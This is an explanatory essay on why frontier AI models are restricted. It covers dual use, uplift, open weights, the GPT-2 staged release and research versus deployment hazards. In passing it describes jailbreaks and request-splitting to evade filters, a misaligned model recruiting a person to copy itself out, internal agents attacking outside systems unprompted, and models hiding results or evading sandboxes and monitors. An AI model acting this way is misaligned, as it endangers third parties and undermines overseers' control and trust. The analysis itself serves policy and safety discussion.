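# Misuse by malicious users as the reason for restricting frontier AI models, and how research hazards differ from deployment hazards

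## What do dual use, misuse and restricted release mean?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers release some of these models to the public with filters that block certain requests, offer some only to approved organisations, and keep some inside the company. One reason they often give for these restrictions is that somebody might misuse a model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into computer systems. Assessing that reason requires a few terms, which organisations in the field do not all use in the same sense.

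### Dual use

"Dual use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military applications. In AI, it describes knowledge or tools that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, gives a biological example in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). A model that has learned about pathogens and biological sequences can help researchers develop a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone modify a dangerous pathogen.

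In software security, the two uses are even more similar. A program that searches code for flaws works the same way for everyone who runs it. An attacker uses the flaw to break in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that a defender with the same program can find the flaw first and patch it.

Dual use is why a developer cannot simply remove a model's dangerous abilities. Filtering hazardous biology from the training data tends to remove useful biology too, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and a worrying ability can still emerge from combinations of harmless-looking text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the materials and technology for bioweapons also often overlap with those for ordinary biological research. A question about growing a virus may look the same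 whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, so developers end up asking who the user is.

### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes misuse from other dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. A hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. In an accident, which the paper calls a mistake, there is no bad intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

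Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their example is a model that gives confident answers which survive human checking, although the model "knows" they are wrong. The example depends heavily on the word "knows", which they concede they use very broadly. They also distinguish structural risks, where harm arises from interactions among many people and systems and no single one is at fault.

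Each danger needs its own remedy. Checking users' identities would not prevent the overloaded power line, and a more obedient model would still follow a user's order to kill. Greater obedience may even increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that other approaches could in principle avoid this.

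Real cases can mix the categories. Shah and colleagues suggest that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. Misuse by the public is a deployment hazard because it can begin only once people outside the developer can use the model. Accidents and misalignment can also occur while the developer is still building and testing the model, so they are research hazards as well.

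### Who the malicious user might be

A malicious user, which much of the industry calls a "bad actor", is a person, group or state that seeks a model's help to cause harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of such users in twelve developers' safety policies. These descriptions vary widely. Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described nobody in particular. Most of the others described users who fall into four types.

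The lone novice appears most clearly in policies on biology and chemistry. G42's policy, for instance, describes an individual "with only introductory biology experience". Experiments need a more precise definition. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines a biology novice as someone who has passed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology or genetics but has not completed a major or minor in the life sciences. Such a novice probably knows more biology than a randomly chosen person, but has little equipment and, without a model, would rely on search engines, published papers and online forums.

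A trained scientist already has laboratory experience, colleagues to ask and perhaps a laboratory. Microsoft's policy refers to people with PhD-level education in related fields. A model might help them in narrower ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests, for instance, that experts could use AI to work in a neighbouring discipline. A chemist who needs some microbiology would be an example.

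An organised group can pool skills and money and divide the work, but the label covers groups with very different abilities. Meta's policy mentions small cells of people with low or moderate skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which builds on work by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, has a category of "moderately capable groups" with hundreds of researchers, PhD-level abilities and the facilities of a biotech company. A finding about Meta's cells would be very weak evidence about these larger groups.

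Finally, a state programme has its own scientists and laboratories, and it can work for years. It may also be able to steal a model or train one. Models may still offer states some help. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

One reason the type of malicious user matters, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, is that few people have both known how to make a bioweapon and wanted to use one. AI could give the necessary skills to people who want to use one but don't know how to make it. If that is right, novices deserve most of the attention, because their lack of skill has so far protected everyone else. But Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly enables novices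 or mainly makes existing experts more efficient. The type of user also determines which barriers are worth building, since refusing a request may be enough to stop a novice but will barely slow a government.

Zhang proposes dropping labels such as "low-skilled" and specifying six attributes before any test begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

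### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Because of legal limits on weapons research, researchers often measure it on harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Suppose they give such a task to three groups of 100 novices, with these (invented) results:

| What the novices could use | Successes out of 100 |
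|---|---|
| The internet alone | 5 |
| The internet and an older model | 12 |
| The internet and the new model | 15 |

With the new model, the novices have ten more successes than with the internet alone, a tripling, and three more than with the older model, an increase of a quarter. The relevant figure for a release decision depends on what they would use if they could not have the new model. If anyone can download the older model, they would use that, so the new model adds three successes. If the older model is behind filters that block the task, they would go back to the internet, so the new model adds ten.

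Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download, comparing them with closed models and ordinary web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model therefore adds minimal risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also says that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

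Always comparing a new model with the latest rival can hide the total increase in risk. If we start again from 5 successes in 100 attempts and five models come out in turn, each adding three successes, the rate rises to 20 in 100, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

Uplift also depends on the type of user. If 70 of 100 trained scientists succeeded with the internet alone and 73 with the new model, their uplift would be three percentage points, compared with ten for the novices. Even then, success at the task doesn't necessarily lead to harm. If making the weapon took a further step that the model didn't help with, and one novice in ten succeeded at that step regardless of how the first one went, the chance of completing both would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. The chance would still triple, but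 the increase would be one percentage point instead of ten. The risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do.

Definitions of "uplift" vary, so readers should check which one a source uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance from AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors. When OpenAI used the word at all, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. A single study can also report more than one uplift figure, as Gupta and colleagues do by measuring separately how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve a plan they already have.

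### Ways to restrict a model

The table runs roughly from the weakest restriction to the strongest.

| Restriction | What the developer does | Who loses access | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests; adds classifiers, separate systems that screen inputs and outputs | Everyone, but only to the blocked material | Yes, by retraining the model or switching off the classifier |
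| Monitoring and bans | Watches patterns of use and closes suspicious accounts | The holders of those accounts | Yes, account by account |
| Vetted access | Gives the model, or a version with fewer refusals, only to approved people or organisations | Everyone without approval | Yes, by approving more users |
| Staged release | Starts with a small group and widens it over time | Everyone outside the current group, for now | Yes, by moving to the next stage |
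| No release | Keeps the model for its own staff | Everyone outside the developer | Yes, at any time |
| No further training | Stops work on a more capable model | Everyone, the developer included, since the model never comes to exist | Yes, by resuming |

The order is only rough, because a staged release can start with fewer users than a vetting scheme and end with the general public. Developers also combine the steps. For example, Shah and colleagues describe using monitoring to control access, by restricting a user who often sets off the safety monitors. Developers may also tie the stricter steps to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards under a company's policy.

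Each of the milder steps lets some misuse through, and most also obstruct legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum lists the main weaknesses. Users can get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose. They can get past filters by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. Filters also block legitimate scientific questions, an error known as a false refusal. Vetting requires reliable credential checks, which can exclude honest researchers who lack the right paperwork. In a staged release, monitoring gets harder as the number of users grows.

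Withholding a model altogether closes those gaps to the public, but the model still exists on the developer's servers, and its staff still have access to it. Only halting training prevents a more capable model from existing, and that doesn't affect the models people already have.

### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Everything in the table assumes that the developer still controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A closed model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, and every request goes through those computers, so the developer can add a filter quickly, close an account or shut down the service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

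A user who downloads the model has a complete working copy and no longer needs the developer. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer cannot revoke existing copies and, by default, does not see what people do with them. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Limits on who may download a model also tend to fail, as Kapoor and colleagues illustrate with Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023. The same freedom has benefits too. Researchers can examine the model closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company.

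Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual malicious users. A determined user can still find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. Similarly, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

If a thief copied the weights of a closed model, its developer would be in much the same position as if it had chosen to release them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind.

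## How do developers argue that the danger lies with malicious users?

A developer that keeps a strong model from the public because of misuse relies on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The same ability serves good and bad ends, so the developer can't simply take out the bad part.
2. Most people who would use the model mean no harm, but a few do.
3. Wide access would give those few an ability they now lack.
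4. The developer can control who gets access.
5. So the developer should limit access while its research goes on.

Limiting access follows fairly easily from the earlier steps, provided that the harm prevented outweighs the benefits lost. Letting research continue also requires assuming that the model does no harm while only its developer has it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, openly makes this assumption for the sake of argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He begins the chapter on misuse by supposing that nobody needs to worry any longer about AI systems acting on their own.

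### What would have to be true

The argument requires that an ability have both beneficial and harmful uses, which is easy to show, and that developers can't easily separate them. If they could, they could remove the dangerous part and give everyone the rest. Some separation is possible. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training the company's public models to discuss subjects such as virology in general terms, while leaving out step-by-step instructions and help with failed laboratory work. This makes the models less useful to a working virologist, but the loss is much smaller than if OpenAI withheld them entirely.

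The argument about a few malicious users depends partly on how many users a model has. If a model has 500 million users and one in ten million of them wants to kill on a large scale (both figures are invented), that makes 50 people. Amodei, like Holden Karnofsky, fears that AI will give such people the skill they lack. He adds that people who already have the skill may be especially unlikely to have the motive, because someone able to release a plague probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose.

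Amodei lists some exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to the difficulty of making or obtaining one.

The 50 people would also have to choose biology and persist with it. Amodei calls this the best objection to his view and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attacker might infect himself, can't easily pick his victims, and may not have the patience for months of work. Amodei replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists do have patience, and that one attack would be enough. Still, he would bet against an attack coming as soon as one became possible. It is hard to see what experiment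 could settle this. Records of failed plots and banned accounts can show that some people try, but not how many more would try if it were easier.

Wide access matters only if the model adds to what malicious users could do without it. Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence on this. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, which led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Such a ratio is little help in judging the size of the danger without knowing the likelihood of success without a model.

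Whether a malicious user succeeds also depends on barriers outside the model, such as access to materials. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. If the law required these companies to screen their orders, a novice with a helpful model would still have trouble getting materials. Amodei supports such a law as an addition to safeguards on models.

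Control over access is the most demanding step. The developer must hold the only copy of the model, or at least the only good one, and must tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient for telling them apart, and that the company needed near perfection. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 100,000, and malicious users send a million such requests, ten get through. Attempts to break safeguards, thefts of weights, and the time that downloadable models take to catch up all provide evidence about this step.

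The assumption that research is safe depends on what happens on the developer's own computers. If a model attacked an outside system during a test with no customer involved, even the best vetting scheme would not have prevented it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI acted on this argument when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold that version, the dataset and the training code. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords and the like).

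In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was the right one. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole, which it did not propose.

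In its February post, OpenAI promised more discussion in six months but gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance to what it called a "staged release".

| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What else it did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The smallest version (124 million parameters) and a paper | Withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code |
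| May | The 355-million version and samples of text from all four versions | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August | The 774-million version | Said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | The full 1.5-billion version, with code and weights | Reported no strong evidence of misuse |

Replication influenced these decisions throughout. In May, OpenAI judged that many others could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe students who reproduced GPT-2 independently in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process. One, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish his model. A group at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI acknowledged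 that other developers had released larger language models by November, and it presented its last stage mainly as a way to complete the test.

OpenAI's partners found that the malicious uses it feared were possible. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, and in one group 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI noted that a person had selected some of the samples, as a real propagandist might. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

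Solaiman and colleagues looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anybody had written the code for it, and the people discussing it understood little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention after the initial release had caused these discussions, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea. The discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

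The lack of misuse is weak evidence about whether withholding the model helped. Only the two smaller versions were public for the first six months. The delay might have worked, or the full model might never have been very dangerous, and the experiment could not show which.

One of OpenAI's reasons for the last release, the small final increase in credibility, also deserves some caution. On a scale of 10, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07, from the 774-million version 6.72 and from the full version 6.91. The final increase was 0.19, but the total increase from the 355-million version was 0.84, more than four times as large.

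Critics at the time disagreed about what, if anything, OpenAI had done wrong. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai posted the day after the announcement, presents a case for release without claiming to settle the matter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to how OpenAI had done so and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

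The online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for release, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold it, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse what they release. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the delay as an attempt to buy time for OpenAI to prepare for misuse and for society to adapt.

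### What developers said in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the main fear had shifted from fake news to biological threats. On 18 June OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach the "High" capability threshold in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. Heidecke told Axios that the company worried less about entirely new threats than about people copying ones that experts already knew well.

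OpenAI's warning contains nearly every step of the argument. The reasoning that helps a model find drugs could also help someone recreate a pathogen, so OpenAI would give the public less detail and work on giving vetted institutions its most helpful models. It would not wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. If a model reached the High threshold, OpenAI would not release it until confident it had reduced the risk enough. The promise did not include stopping the training of such models. Futurism objected to this, complaining that OpenAI seemed to be "doubling down" on building the models it was warning about.

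OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on assumptions that are hard to test, and that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. Every danger in the warning involves a person who means harm. Some of these dangers, such as theft of the weights or harm by OpenAI's own staff, can arise before release, and OpenAI described defences against both. A year later, in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI repeated the point about dual use and praised GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research.

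Amodei's essays also cover dangers other than misuse. The January essay lists five kinds of danger, and the first is that AI systems might turn against people without being told to. Amodei rejects the view that this is inevitable, but he reports that Anthropic has seen misaligned behaviour in its own models during testing. His list also includes economic disruption, which doesn't require a malicious user either.

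A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei presented Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that AI had become a serious danger to computer security. He proposed that governments test the strongest models, or have others test them, and have the power to block or reverse their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Neither loss of control nor automated research requires a malicious user. Blocking release also addresses these two less well than cyberattacks and biological weapons, because it would do little about a model that went out of control in the laboratory. Amodei also asked for prompt reports of safety incidents and better security for model weights.

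Amodei's position changed more clearly in September, when he called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. Controlling customers' access would not have helped with either problem.

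Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call. But he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's suggestion is nearly the same as the conclusion of the misuse argument, and it doesn't address either of Amodei's reasons.

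In November, Amodei (2026) discussed both kinds of danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards, while whether developers lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He still thought a pause in AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted the law to set speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Such limits would restrict the research itself, whereas controlling access to models lets it continue.

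Meta mentions small groups of malicious users in its safety policy, while Google DeepMind's approach covers misalignment and accidents as well as misuse.

### The dispute over motives

People have doubted these warnings since GPT-2. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern discussed accusations that the company wanted to generate hype. The suspicion makes sense, because calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very powerful, which customers and investors like to hear.

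Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day, though it allowed that the argument might be sincere. Anthropic updates its products often, so the coincidence doesn't prove much. The financial interest is more substantial. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted the same tension at xAI, which had raised $20 billion to build faster.

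Critics also charge that warnings protect the leading companies from competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei also backs limits on selling advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. These policies might reduce misuse, because a copied model may lack the original's filters, but they would also protect Anthropic's lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. He knows that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests.

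A developer might also lack the chips to serve a large model to everyone. Limiting the model to a few organisations would then solve a supply problem, and safety would be a convenient explanation. This is conjecture unless the developer publishes what capacity it had, but from outside, the restriction would look the same whether the motive was safety or supply.

Defenders reply that restrictions cost money. Amodei says the classifiers that screen for biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. The second claim is his account of his own company. The 5% is a real but modest expense, and a developer can still charge the few customers who get a restricted model.

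Amodei's consistency is better evidence. Ojha observed in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Amodei also co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

Outside testers can check whether a model is as capable as its developer claims. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an unreleased model and found that it scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other model SecureBio had examined. This result counts against the idea that developers invent the abilities they warn about. It doesn't show that a novice could make a virus, since that takes more than answering questions. It also doesn't show why developers give these warnings, since a company that wanted publicity could advertise a real ability.

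What the developer does later could tell us more:

| If the motive is | The restriction should end when | In the meantime, expect |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Safeguards pass tests that the developer set in advance, or the ability is freely available elsewhere | Restrictions aimed at dangerous subjects |
| Marketing | The product is ready for a paid launch | Dramatic claims and few test results |
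| Scarce computing capacity | New chips arrive or running costs fall | Limits on how much people use the model, whatever the subject |
| Protection from competitors | A rival catches up | Refusal of access to rivals and critics, even those who would pass vetting |

OpenAI released GPT-2 as others caught up, which is consistent with both worry about misuse and a wish to protect its lead. Filters on a single subject are better evidence of a developer's motive. A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons uses extra computing capacity and leaves the model on sale for other uses, so neither a shortage of chips nor a wish for mystique explains it well. Those explanations are more plausible when a developer withholds a whole model and publishes little about why.

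Developers' warnings about malicious users can be true even if they serve the developers' own interests. The motive matters mainly because developers produce much of the evidence and decide who can check it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access to the next model.

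## How does a research hazard differ from a deployment hazard?

The argument for restricting access assumes that a model does no harm while only its developer has it. This is true of deployment hazards, which can cause harm only if the developer releases the model, but not of research hazards, which can cause harm even if the developer never releases it.

By this standard, a public chatbot helping someone grow a dangerous virus is a deployment hazard, while a model breaking into another company's systems during a test is a research hazard. "Research" here also includes storing a model, which creates a risk of theft, and using it for everyday work inside the company.

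"Research hazard" and "deployment hazard" are not standard terms. Developers' policies usually refer to development, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, describes a research stage, in which models run in sandboxes (computing environments closed off from other systems); internal deployment, in which employees use the models for practical work; and external deployment. Despite its name, internal deployment creates research hazards, because the public still has no access to the models.

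Internal deployment may also be riskier than the research stage. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that reported on OpenAI's post, the risk rises because employees can let a model reach more of the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

### Routes to harm

| Route | Type of hazard | Does withholding the model block it? | What would block or narrow it |
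|---|---|---|---|
| An outside user asks the model for help with an attack | Deployment | Yes | Refusals, classifiers, account bans, vetted access |
| A thief copies the weights | Research | No | Tight limits on who can reach the weights; encryption; alarms |
| Others build on methods that the developer published | Research | No | Review before publication; leaving out details |
| An internal agent acts beyond its task | Research | No | Isolation from the internet; monitoring; better alignment; stopping the run |
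| An insider uses the model to cause harm | Research | No | Limits on staff access; logs; approval by a second person |
| Rivals hurry to copy the model | Either | Partly | Rules that bind every developer; less publicity for new abilities |

Withholding a model from release reliably blocks only outside users. Two of the other routes to harm, theft and insiders, also involve a malicious person, so misuse is not only a deployment hazard. A developer worried about malicious users has reason to control access inside the company as well.

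A thief can copy a model's weights even if the developer never sold access to the model. Anthropic (2026) describes the defences it planned for models that needed its stricter protections. Staff would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to access the weights, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic would also use fake weights as bait for intruders.

The protection a model needs depends on whom the developer wants to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for those models need not cover sophisticated insiders, and it explains why in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its main worry in biology was that many people would get a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals across many subjects, seemed more likely than theft to cause this, and few employees could steal the weights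 anyway.

That reasoning works if the thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer. If the thief posts them online, many people get an unguarded model, and the developer cannot fix the problem the way it could fix a jailbreak.

Publishing methods can spread an ability even if the weights stay secure, as students showed when they recreated GPT-2. But other researchers need those methods to check a developer's claims and improve defences.

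Agents used inside an AI company are the hardest case for the misuse argument, because they can cause harm that nobody intends. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a programming environment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* followed two incidents with unreleased OpenAI models in July 2026. In it, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the danger to an aeroplane that crashes on bystanders during a test flight. Unlike passengers, who can choose not to board, the bystanders have no say in the risk.

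An agent could also do harm quietly. Transformer describes a model that manipulates numbers, hides inconvenient results or steers researchers towards false leads while helping to build its successor. A capable model could do this only if developers relied on it heavily, as they increasingly do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knew about, or that appears only in some contexts, was more likely to come from its own use than from outside use.

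Insiders often have access to a more dangerous version of a model than customers do. Researchers who test a model's abilities may use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the public version's refusals. A malicious employee could use that version for a cyberattack or pass its weights to a foreign government, and vetting customers would not prevent either. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers be able to show that even employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It says the controls should also restrain the chief executive.

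Competitors can respond to a model's announcement even if the developer never releases it. If the developer publishes the model's test scores, competitors learn that the ability is within reach, and their customers or investors may want it. Withholding the model keeps competitors from training on its outputs, but they still face pressure to catch up.

A ban on release can make some research hazards worse. The strongest model stays inside the developer's organization, the one place where it can influence the next model, and outsiders can't look for its flaws. A developer therefore can't assume that an unreleased model is safe to keep indefinitely, though this doesn't justify releasing a dangerous one.

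Some cases are borderline. Suppose a model picks up a harmful goal in training, behaves well inside the company and causes harm only after release. The model could have caused harm without being released, so there is a research hazard, but release gives it far more opportunities. Filters on users' requests would probably miss the problem, so the developer would have to find it during testing.

Early access for partners is also ambiguous. If a developer gives a security firm access to an unreleased model, the public still can't use it, but people outside the developer can. The dangers from those people are deployment hazards, even if the developer describes the arrangement as testing.

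### Asilomar and the bird-flu dispute

Biologists faced the same problem earlier, because a biology experiment can itself be dangerous. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could escape and make people ill, even if no one meant any harm or published the work.

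The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk, such as the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They left a few experiments off limits. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar dealt almost entirely with a research hazard.

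The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was more complicated. It began in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

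People objected to the work for reasons that called for different remedies:

- A laboratory accident was possible from the day the teams made the viruses. Editing their papers would not have reduced that risk. Better containment would have, and so would not doing the experiments.
- Publication could show other people how to make such a virus. In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the papers without the details needed to repeat the work.
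- Later misuse also required a reader with the skill, the equipment and the wish to use the information. Governments could try to stop such a person even after publication, for instance by controlling materials.

In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting about a year. Unlike the board's proposed cuts to the papers, the pause addressed the risk of accidents. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and withdrew its objection to publishing them, though it was divided over Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer. Supporters argued that people monitoring wild birds could look for the mutations the teams had found. Critics doubted that this benefit justified the risk of creating the viruses, a risk that did not depend on whether the papers were published.

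The comparison has limits. Someone who read the H5N1 papers would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it without any skill. The escape of an AI model can therefore also be a dangerous publication.

### How company policies draw the line

OpenAI builds the distinction into its capability thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reach High, and also during development for models that reach Critical.

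The details are less tidy:

| Ability | What High requires | What Critical requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security for the model; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Cyberattack | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
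| AI self-improvement | Security for the model | The same halt |

OpenAI therefore treats theft as a research hazard at the High level and above, whatever the subject. It requires more safeguards for cyberattack capabilities because a model that can break into computers might also get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. OpenAI could then lose the ability to track every other danger. For biology at the High level, OpenAI assumes that the model is safe enough inside the company as long as nobody steals it. This overlooks insiders with legitimate access, who could misuse the model without stealing it.

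OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Even with these conditions, a careless release by one company could weaken safeguards at another.

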